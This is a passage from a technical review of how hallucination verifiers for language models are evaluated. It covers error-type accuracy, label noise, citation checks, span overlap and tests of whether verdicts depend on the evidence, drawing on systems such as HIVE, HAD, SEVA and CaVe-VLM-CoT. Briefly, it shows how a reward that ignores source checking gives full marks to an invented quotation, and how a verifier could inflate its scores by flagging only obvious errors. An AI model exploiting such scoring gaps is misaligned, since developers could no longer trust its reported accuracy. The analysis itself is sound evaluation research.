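4. HIVE catches 0.614 × 0.8873, or 54.5% of all answers, so about 72% of the hallucinations it catches receive the right type.

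This estimate assumes that the test set has the same hallucination rate as the whole dataset, that the type always agrees with the decision, and that the thresholded score produces nearly the same decisions as the written records. Using the rates for the written digit instead changes the results to about 65% and 74%.

Zhao and colleagues report enough to repeat the calculation for HotpotQA and for LLaDA on TriviaQA:

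| Setting | Type accuracy | Estimated share with the right type, all hallucinated answers | Estimated share with the right type, caught hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, HotpotQA | 66.24% | 67% | 72% |
| Dream, TriviaQA | 69.76% | 64% | 72% |
| LLaDA, HotpotQA | 70.82% | 73% | 78% |
| LLaDA, TriviaQA | 72.43% | 69% | 78% |

Overall type accuracy can misrank datasets by how well HIVE identifies the type of hallucination. For both diffusion models, overall type accuracy is higher on TriviaQA, but HIVE assigns the right type to a larger share of the hallucinated answers on HotpotQA. The overall figure is higher on TriviaQA because it has more correct answers and HIVE accepts a larger share of them.

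Conditional type accuracy can also mislead on its own. A verifier could raise it by flagging only the most obvious errors, whose types are easy to recognise. Reporting recall alongside it would reveal this.

### How label noise limits the type score

All of these figures measure agreement with automatic labels. In the human audit, the automatic labels matched the final human labels in 78.33% of cases for the type and 92.50% for the decision. A verifier that always chose the final human type would therefore be marked wrong whenever the automatic type differed.

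If the audit figure covers all 120 answers, the automatic type was probably right for about 92% of the answers labelled correct and 65% of those labelled hallucinated. With Dream's hallucination rates, an ideal verifier would then have a type accuracy of about 75% on TriviaQA and 70% on NQOpenLike. HIVE's 69.76% and 61.52% are about 5 and 8 points below these rough ceilings.

The 65% comes from only 60 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 76%.

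A verifier can also exceed the ceiling by learning the judge's mistakes. HIVE seems to match the automatic type for 72% to 78% of the hallucinations it catches, while the human annotators matched that type for perhaps 65% of the answers labelled hallucinated. The two groups of answers differ and the audit is small, so this is only weak evidence that HIVE has learned some of the judge's mistakes. Running HIVE on the 120 audited answers and comparing its types with the human ones would test this better.

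Overlapping categories add to the noise. If an answer leaves out one required name and gets another wrong, a reasonable person could call it either incomplete or a factual error. The judge's priority rules determine the label, but exact-match scoring then partly tests whether the verifier has learned those rules.

Developers could reduce this problem by grouping types according to what the system does next, then scoring whether the model picks the right group. If a system sends both factual errors and fabrications to a reviewer, confusing the two makes no difference. Confusing a fabrication with an incomplete answer could matter much more if the system returns incomplete answers to the generator without review. Accuracy on these broader groups would be more relevant to the user and probably less affected by noisy labels.

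### Eleven categories in one model

A longer list of error types can give more specific diagnoses, but the types can also be easier to confuse. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned verifiers that choose among eleven error types, mark the wrong words and write a correction in one pass. The main model, HAD-14B, is built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. OpenAI's GPT-4o created its training errors by altering correct outputs from tasks such as summarisation, dialogue and mathematics.

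The test set has 1,124 altered outputs and as many correct ones. Two annotators checked every altered output against its intended type. Only 66.37% of the initial examples passed, and the team edited or removed the others, so this test set should have cleaner types than HIVE's. These are the results for each category:

| Category | What is wrong with the output | Examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
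| Task type inconsistency | It performs a different task | 40 | 63.1% |
| Task requirement inconsistency | It breaks an instruction about format, length, subject or tone | 102 | 47.1% |
| Contradiction with input | It conflicts with the supplied text | 150 | 71.4% |
| Baseless information | It adds something that the supplied text does not support | 127 | 84.8% |
| Information omission | It leaves out required details from the supplied text | 95 | 70.7% |
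| Contradiction within output | It contradicts itself or reasons badly | 152 | 74.5% |
| Structural incoherence | It is repetitive or disjointed | 197 | 89.7% |
| Factual recall error | It gets a single fact wrong | 66 | 35.9% |
| Factual inference error | It confuses or misinterprets real facts | 54 | 26.9% |
| Fabricated entity | It invents a person, object or concept | 74 | 81.5% |
| Fictional attribution | It invents a claim or quotation about something real | 67 | 70.5% |
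| No hallucination | Nothing | 1,124 | 86.5% |

In the main results, HAD-14B's decisions are 89.10% accurate and its types 83.05%. The table above seems to come from a different evaluation. Its counts imply accuracies of about 86.6% for decisions and 76.2% for types, and its macro-F1 is 66.88%, compared with 76.29% in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the gap between decision and type accuracy could be about 6 points or about 10.

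Half of the outputs in the test set are correct, which again raises the type accuracy. According to the counts behind the table, HAD-14B gave the right type to about 66% of the altered outputs and 76% of those it caught. These figures are close to the estimates for HIVE, although HAD has almost twice as many error types. The tasks and labels are too different for a direct comparison.

The two lowest F1 scores are for factual recall and factual inference errors, which HIVE would mostly combine as "factual_error". Xu and colleagues attribute these scores largely to missed hallucinations, because the model often lacks the knowledge to see that a claim is false. The F1 score for one type therefore depends on whether the model detects the hallucination as well as whether it names the right type. A developer who saw only the F1 score of 26.9% might rewrite the definition of an inference error when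 the model needed more information.

An experiment with retrieved text supports this explanation. When the team added five Wikipedia passages to the input, F1 rose from 26.9% to 52.2% for inference errors and from 81.5% to 98.0% for fabricated entities, but by only two points for recall errors. The test set has just 54 inference errors, but a gain of 25 points is too large to dismiss as noise.

Xu and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the same data with only a yes-or-no decision as its target. This is the comparison that HIVE lacks, and the result is mixed:

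| Benchmark | Measure | Full record | Decision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAD's own test set | Accuracy | 89.10% | 87.77% |
| HaluEval, question answering | Accuracy | 86.65% | 92.37% |
| HaluEval, summaries | Accuracy | 81.36% | 84.63% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | Accuracy | 82.33% | 82.16% |
| HaluEval, general | Accuracy | 79.94% | 76.55% |
| FactCHD | Micro-F1 | 66.82% | 60.18% |
| FaithBench | Macro-F1 | 45.45% | 54.97% |

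The extra fields don't consistently help or harm the decision. The full record includes the wrong words and a correction as well as the type, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the type.

HAD can also report only one error per output, which affects how its types should be scored. If a summary contains both an invented name and an omission, one type has to be left out, and exact-match scoring would penalise a verifier that left out the one in the reference label. The test set avoids this problem because each altered output has one intended error, but text that models write on their own often has several.

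### Flagging an error before naming it

A verifier can instead decide whether there is an error, then choose a type only if there is one. EVIGEN, the verifier for clinical rationales, does this with the probabilities from a single model. It has seven labels for each step: "correct", five specific errors, and a general negative label that its training data use for whole sections that contain a fault.

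The general label causes trouble when the verifier simply picks the most probable of the seven. It receives about half of the total probability, and the accuracy of this method is 63.7%. Li and colleagues therefore use the probability of "correct" to flag a step, remove "correct" and the general label, and rescale the other five:

P(type k | error) = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅)

Suppose the general label has a probability of 0.509, "correct" has 0.001, factual inaccuracy 0.27, hallucination 0.12, and the remaining three types 0.10 together. The general label is the most probable of the seven, but a clinician learns nothing about the fault from it. If we remove the general label and "correct" and divide the other probabilities by their sum, factual inaccuracy has a probability of 0.27/0.49, or 55%. The division doesn't change the order of the five types, so the benefit comes from removing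 the two labels.

This method assigns the right type to 88.2% of flagged steps. That conditional type accuracy is 24.5 points higher than the 63.7% accuracy for choosing among all seven labels, but the gain partly reflects an easier task.

The errors are also synthetic, and some leave obvious traces. One type reverses or changes a numerical score, and another attributes a quotation to the wrong document. Li and colleagues have no human labels for the error types in naturally generated rationales, so the 88.2% may not hold for those rationales.

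EVIGEN also shows why a threshold should come from data. The team adjusts the raw probability p of "correct" with Platt scaling, which fits two constants on held-out patients:

Adjusted probability = σ(1.648 × logit(p) + 10.41)

Here logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and σ converts the result back to a probability. The verifier flags steps with an adjusted probability below 0.5, which corresponds to a raw probability below about 0.0018. Applying the 0.5 threshold to the raw values would flag far too many correct steps.

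HaluGate goes further and uses separate models for detection and explanation. It comes from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, and checks answers against the results of tools such as database searches. One small model labels every token in the answer as supported or hallucinated, and a program joins neighbouring hallucinated tokens into spans. Another model then classifies each span as contradicted by the tool's result, supported by it or neither.

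In vLLM's HaluGate example, a tool result gives the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, but the answer gives 1950 and 500 metres. The detector marks "1950" and "500 meters", and the explainer labels both as contradictions. If the explainer finds that the tool result supports a marked span, HaluGate drops the flag, so the explainer can also correct the detector's decision.

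The developers first tried one model that gave each token one of five labels, including "supported", "contradiction" and "fabrication". Its F1 was 21.7%, while the yes-or-no detector had an F1 of 59% on hallucinated tokens. They conclude that token-level classification cannot determine why something is wrong.

The evidence is too limited to support such a general claim. The announcement doesn't describe the test set or how the five-class F1 was averaged. If it is a macro-F1, a few rare classes could account for most of the drop. The announcement also gives no F1 for the complete two-stage system, so the experiment doesn't show how much the separation helped. HAD's results suggest that a single model can learn many types when it reads the whole output and assigns one label, which is easier than explaining every token separately.

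### SEVA's types have no accuracy score

Yuan and colleagues report how often SEVA predicts each of its six types on ClearFacts, but not how often those predictions are right:

| Error type | Share of diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | 37% |
| Scope inflation | 23% |
| Entity substitution | 15% |
| Numerical exaggeration | 11% |
| Negation flip | 8% |
| Temporal shift | 6% |

They interpret the large share of fabrications as a sign that SEVA chooses this type when it is uncertain. That is possible, especially since the diagnosis reward accepts any type on the list. But fabrications may also be common among the unsupported claims in ClearFacts, and the shares alone can't show which explanation is right.

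SEVA's decision errors set an upper limit on how often its error types can be right. SEVA flags about 855 claims in ClearFacts, but the sources support about 307 of them. Any error type is wrong for a supported claim, so at most about 64% of SEVA's diagnoses can be right, even if it names the type of every real error correctly.

The paper gives accuracies of 42% for entity substitution and 78% for fabrication when it explains how the self-training loop chooses new examples. However, the loop's evaluation data have reference labels only for the decision, and the paper doesn't explain how it sorted the claims into types. The figures may therefore show how often SEVA made the right decision for claims of each type.

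In a small audit, two people could independently assign types to 200 of the unsupported claims in ClearFacts without seeing SEVA's output. How often they agreed would show whether the six categories are distinct enough to score, and their final labels could be used to measure SEVA's conditional type accuracy.

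## Checking the evidence and the rationale

A verifier can get both the decision and the error type right and still quote a passage that does not exist, or give a reason that had nothing to do with its decision. There are four separate things to check:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the cited item exist? | Look up the passage, document number or step-layer pair |
| Does it match the source word for word? | Search the source for the quoted text |
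| Does it support the judgement? | Have a person or an entailment model compare the quoted text with the claim |
| Did the judgement depend on it? | Remove or change the item and run the verifier again |

An entailment model is a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another.

Evidence can pass some of these tests and fail others. In one of SEVA's examples, the claim is that a drug "reduced mortality by 30%", while the source text is that the treatment "decreased death rates by approximately one-third". SEVA quotes both phrases exactly, marks them as a match and explains that 30% and one-third are equivalent. Yuan and colleagues present this as a good output, but a strict reader might not accept 30% for a figure closer to 33%. The example also doesn't show whether SEVA would have rejected the claim if the source had given a different number.

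### What HIVE's field checks measure

Zhao and colleagues compare four fields of each record with its target. The decision and type must match, the evidence field must contain the same 16 pairs in the same order, and the rationale must be an identical string. Full-schema exact match is the share of records that pass all four checks.

The prompt already lists the pairs, so the evidence check measures whether the verifier copies them. The rationale check measures whether the verifier reproduces an automatically written sentence, including the suspect span that the judge picked. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence check does not measure the "causal importance" of the hidden states, and that a matching rationale is not evidence of a faithful explanation.

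A full match requires the right type, so dividing exact match by type accuracy gives the share of right-type records that also pass the other checks:

| Setting | Type accuracy | Full-schema exact match | Full matches among right-type records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, HotpotQA | 66.24% | 58.87% | 89% |
| Dream, NQOpenLike | 61.52% | 47.34% | 77% |
| Dream, TriviaQA | 69.76% | 65.86% | 94% |
| LLaDA, HotpotQA | 70.82% | 53.60% | 76% |
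| LLaDA, NQOpenLike | 67.39% | 31.11% | 46% |
| LLaDA, TriviaQA | 72.43% | 60.49% | 84% |

### Why one setting falls to 31%

On LLaDA's NQOpenLike answers, about 1,174 records have the right type but only 542 match in full. Nearly all of the other 632 must have failed on the pairs or the rationale, because only 10 outputs were invalid JSON and the accuracy figures appear to leave those out. The evaluation script computes a separate rate for each of these fields, but the paper doesn't report the rates, so readers can only infer the cause.

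The rationale seems more likely to be the problem. If an answer is hallucinated, the verifier has to quote the exact span the judge chose. If the answer is correct, there is no suspect span, so the target is presumably a fixed sentence that the verifier can memorize. Exact match should therefore be higher on datasets with more correct answers. For both diffusion models, it is highest on TriviaQA, which has the most correct answers, and lowest on NQOpenLike, which has the fewest.

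But this doesn't explain the gap between the two diffusion models on NQOpenLike, where their hallucination rates are almost the same. Suppose every correct answer that HIVE passes gets a full match. Removing those answers from both figures leaves an estimate for hallucinated answers with the right type:

| Dataset | Dream | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 86% | 69% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 73% |
| NQOpenLike | 68–77% | 28–46% |

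The NQOpenLike estimates are ranges because the paper does not report how many correct answers HIVE passes there.

LLaDA's records match less often on all three datasets. Its answers may contain more words around the error, which would give the judge more places to start and end the span. The NQOpenLike verifiers also had the least training data, so they had fewer examples of the judge's output to learn from. LLaDA on NQOpenLike has both disadvantages, and only a small share of its answers are correct.

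Copying errors could also produce a score this low. The 16 pairs contain 32 numbers, and one wrong number fails the whole record. If the verifier copied each number correctly 97.6% of the time, it would get all 32 right in 46% of records (0.976³² ≈ 0.46), as in the table. Errors this frequent would be surprising in such a simple task, but only the separate rate for the pairs could rule them out.

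Many of the failures may be harmless. In the Castor and Pollux example, the target rationale quotes "Leda (or Leta)". A verifier that quoted only "Leda" would fail, even though it had correctly identified the wrong name. It would also fail if it wrote "probably hallucinated" instead of "likely hallucinated", or swapped two of the pairs. The scores of 31.11% and 65.86% therefore don't measure the share of explanations that are good.

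### Why SEVA's alignment score is close to 1

SEVA's alignment score of 0.997 comes from the same rules as the training reward. The rules don't include checking quotations against their sources, so the high score doesn't show that the evidence is accurate.

Consider SEVA's example about a study with "500 participants from 12 countries", where the source mentions "8 different nations". The two entries below are invented, and the scores assume that the rules measure length in characters:

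| | Accurate entry | False entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim span | "12" | "12 countries" |
| Source span | "8" | "12 countries on four continents" |
| Status | mismatch | match |
| Points for having both spans | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Points for a permitted status | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Points for length | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Score** | **0.8** | **1.0** |

The false entry has an invented quotation and the wrong status, yet it gets full marks. The accurate one loses points because both of its spans are shorter than three characters.

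The 0.997 therefore measures how completely SEVA fills in the fields. The rise from 0.917 during reinforcement learning is also hard to interpret, because 28% of outputs failed the format check before that stage. If those outputs had no alignments and scored 0, the average could not have been above 0.72. The 0.917 probably excludes at least some of the failed outputs, so the two averages may cover different sets of claims.

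### Citations that point to the wrong text

When the output cites evidence by number, such as "Text Evidence 5", a program can check whether that item exists. This catches numbers that are out of range, but not valid numbers that point to the wrong text.

Rao, Raza and Ramachandram (2026), in *CaVe-VLM-CoT*, describe how checking citations can go wrong even when the model cites correctly. Their system answers multiple-choice questions, many with images. One model writes its reasoning with numbered citations to retrieved passages. A verifier checks each citation and can send the system back to search for better evidence. The verifier rebuilds the numbered list of passages itself, so Rao and colleagues warn that it must apply exactly the same filters and limits as the first model's prompt.

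Suppose the first model sees ten passages and the verifier's filter drops the third. The original passage 5 becomes passage 4 in the verifier's list, so a correct citation to passage 5 leads the verifier to a different text. A citation to passage 10 has no match because the list now has only nine passages. The verifier would then report correct citations as fabricated and trigger needless searches. Giving each passage a permanent identifier or storing a short quotation with each citation number would prevent this.

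Readers could misread HIVE's pairs of step and layer numbers in a similar way. Dream has 28 layers, and the example includes layer 27, so the count apparently starts at 0. The step number seems to give a position among the eight steps HIVE keeps, out of 64. If so, (2, 27) means the final layer at step 59, but a reader could easily take it to mean step 2 of 64.

### Exact quotations and overlapping spans

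For quoted evidence, the simplest useful measure is the verbatim rate:

Verbatim rate = quoted spans found in the correct text / all quoted spans

The program should ignore differences in capital letters, spacing and quotation marks, but not changes of wording. One of SEVA's published examples quotes "lowering GHG output" from a source that spells out "greenhouse gas". This abbreviation is harmless and may have been introduced when the paper was written, but a program that accepted loose paraphrases would also accept some invented quotations. Having a person check near misses would be safer.

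A verifier can get a high verbatim rate without providing useful evidence, for example by quoting single common words. SEVA can mark part of a claim as "not found", which leaves no quotation to check, so developers should report how often this happens. They could also run an entailment model on the full source for each "not found" entry, because the entry is wrong if the information appears anywhere in the source.

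If the test data mark the right span, overlap is a fairer measure than an exact match:

Span precision = characters in both spans / characters in the predicted span

Span recall = characters in both spans / characters in the reference span

The reward for span detection in RL4HS combines these two into an F1 score. Here is how they would treat three possible spans from the Castor and Pollux answer, with the judge's span as the reference:

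| Predicted span | Exact match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leda (or Leta)" | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| "Leda" | No | 100% | 29% |
| "was Leda (or Leta) in Greek mythology" | No | 38% | 100% |

The verifier now gets partial credit for finding the error, and the two measures show whether it quoted too little or too much. "Leda" still gets low recall, although a person might prefer it to the judge's version. Comparing the verifier's quote with several acceptable reference spans for each answer, and using the best match as the score, would help.

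### Whether the evidence supports the judgement

An accurate quotation can still be irrelevant. The FEVER dataset of 2018 introduced a measure for this, now known as the FEVER score, which gives credit for a label only if the evidence is sufficient:

FEVER score = claims with the right label and sufficient evidence / all claims

For a supported or refuted claim, the system must return every sentence in at least one evidence set that annotators marked as sufficient. Suppose the claim is that a film's director was born in Vienna. If one sentence names the director and another gives the birthplace, a system that returns only the first gets no credit. Claims labelled NotEnoughInfo need no evidence.

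This is much stricter than checking the label alone, but systems may return several sentences, and irrelevant ones usually don't lower the score. Good evidence that the annotators overlooked also doesn't count. Yuan and colleagues test SEVA on 200 FEVER claims but report only how well it predicts the label.

When no one has marked the right evidence, developers can use an entailment model. In CaVe-VLM-CoT, each citation to a text gets 1 point if the cited passage entails the claim, 0.5 if it is neutral and 0 if it contradicts it. Citation precision is the average:

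Citation precision = total points / number of citations

The half point for neutral passages is generous. If four of ten citations support their claims, five are irrelevant and one contradicts its claim, the precision is 65%, although only 40% of the citations provide support. A system whose citations were all irrelevant would score 50%.

The formula for citation recall has a different problem. It divides the number of citations by the number of factual sentences, with a maximum of 1, so three citations in one sentence can make up for two sentences with none. A stricter version would be:

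Supported share = factual sentences with a supporting citation / all factual sentences

Rao and colleagues also measure the share of factual sentences that at least one retrieved passage entails, whether or not the model cites it. On 1,000 school science questions from ScienceQA, the system answered 87.1% correctly, but the passages supported only 40.8% of its factual sentences. On 500 university-level questions from MMMU, the figures were 55.2% and 15.3%. The system therefore often reaches the right answer without evidence for its reasoning, which accuracy alone would not show.

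These figures depend on the accuracy of the entailment model used to produce them. CaVe-VLM-CoT's own 32-billion-parameter verifier made the expected decision in only 52.5% of cases. The expected decisions came from automatic scores rather than people, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to verifier errors. Before relying on a model to check evidence, developers should compare a sample of its judgements with human ones.

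The system also shows why support and dependence need separate tests. After the first model finishes writing, a separate program looks for claims without citations and attaches passages that seem to match. Adding this program and the verifier raised citation precision from 24.9% to 54.3%. The added citations may well support the claims, and the model had those passages in its prompt, but a citation added afterwards is not evidence that the model used the passage.

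### What ratings of explanations measure

People can judge qualities of a rationale that string matching misses. Si and colleagues asked people to compare FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples and took the majority vote:

| Quality | FaithLens better | Tie | GPT-4o better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Helpfulness | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Readability | 15% | 63% | 23% |

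FaithLens clearly leads in informativeness and helpfulness. GPT-4o's lead in readability could be chance with so few examples. GPT-4.1, which rated the two models' explanations separately, favoured the same model as the human raters on each quality. This gives some support for using a model as the rater, but two models are too few to establish that its ratings generally agree with people's.

An explanation that reads well can get a high rating without reflecting how the model decided. GPT-4.1 gave FaithLens's explanations an average of 90.4%, but gave the reasoning FaithLens writes before them 75.5%. That reasoning may have had more influence on the label, but it is less useful to a reader. FaithLens's explanation reward has the same limitation, because it tests whether another model can use the explanation, not whether FaithLens used it.

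GPT-4.1's ratings also don't cover wrong labels. A persuasive explanation for a wrong label could do more harm than the label alone, because a reviewer may be less likely to question the judgement. Developers could test this by showing people right and wrong judgements, with and without the rationale, and measuring how often they accept the wrong ones.

### Testing whether the decision depended on the evidence

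The most direct test of dependence is to change the evidence and see whether the judgement changes. Zhao and colleagues did this with the hidden states that HIVE receives from the diffusion model. These are the AUROC results for two settings, along with those of the text-only verifiers:

| Evidence given to the verifier | LLaDA, HotpotQA | Dream, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| The selector's 16 items | 90.94% | 92.36% |
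| None, removed only at test time | 85.71% | 86.64% |
| 16 random items | 84.86% | 85.85% |
| Shuffled items | Not tested | 88.57% |
| None, in training or testing | 89.21% | 88.54% |

HIVE's score uses the hidden states, since removing them makes a difference. Shuffling them, which breaks the match between the evidence and the answer, lowered AUROC to almost exactly the text-only verifier's level.

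However, removing the evidence at test time exaggerates its value. The verifier had 16 evidence vectors in every training example, so it never learned to work without them. On LLaDA's HotpotQA answers, removing them lowered performance by 5.23 points, but a verifier trained without hidden evidence scored only 1.73 points below HIVE. Testing with random items may also be misleading if the verifier learned only from items that the selector chose. Training another verifier on random items would be a fairer test of the selector.

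These experiments are about the vectors that HIVE receives, not the pairs that it writes. They can't show that the listed pairs or the rationale explain a particular decision. To test the pairs, developers could remove one item at a time and measure the change in the hallucination score s:

Δⱼ = s(all 16 items) − s(all items except j)

If the items that the selector ranks highest usually caused the largest changes, readers could learn something about the decision from the list. Developers could also leave the vectors unchanged and alter only the list in the prompt. If the verifier copied the new list into its record but made the same decision, readers could learn nothing about the decision from that list.

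The suspect span in HIVE's rationale would be easier to test. Developers could replace "Leda (or Leta)" with the correct answer, "Helen", and run the whole system again. HIVE's hidden states come from the original answer, so developers would have to generate new ones or use the text-only verifier. The hallucination score should fall sharply after this correction but barely change if they reword a harmless part of the answer instead.

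For SEVA, they could remove the quoted passage from the source and measure how much the probability of the original label falls:

Drop = P(label | claim, full source) − P(label | claim, source without the quotation)

Removing an unquoted passage of similar length would show how much of the drop comes merely from damaging the text.

Deleting the evidence from the source is a good test for claims that SEVA accepts, because a claim without its supporting passage should become Not Attributable. It doesn't work well for claims that SEVA rejects. Suppose a claim says that a study involved 12 countries, but the source says "8 different nations". If we delete that phrase, the claim is still unsupported, so the label should stay the same even if SEVA relied on the phrase. A better test is to change "8" to "12" in the source. If SEVA still rejects the claim, its decision did not depend on the mismatch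 that it reported.

Developers could test whether SEVA's reasoning steps influence its label by replacing a correct step with a wrong one and letting the model continue. Devasier ran a similar test with LLaDA-8B. If the label rarely changed, a reviewer could still use the alignments to check it, but shouldn't treat the reasoning steps as an account of how SEVA reached it.
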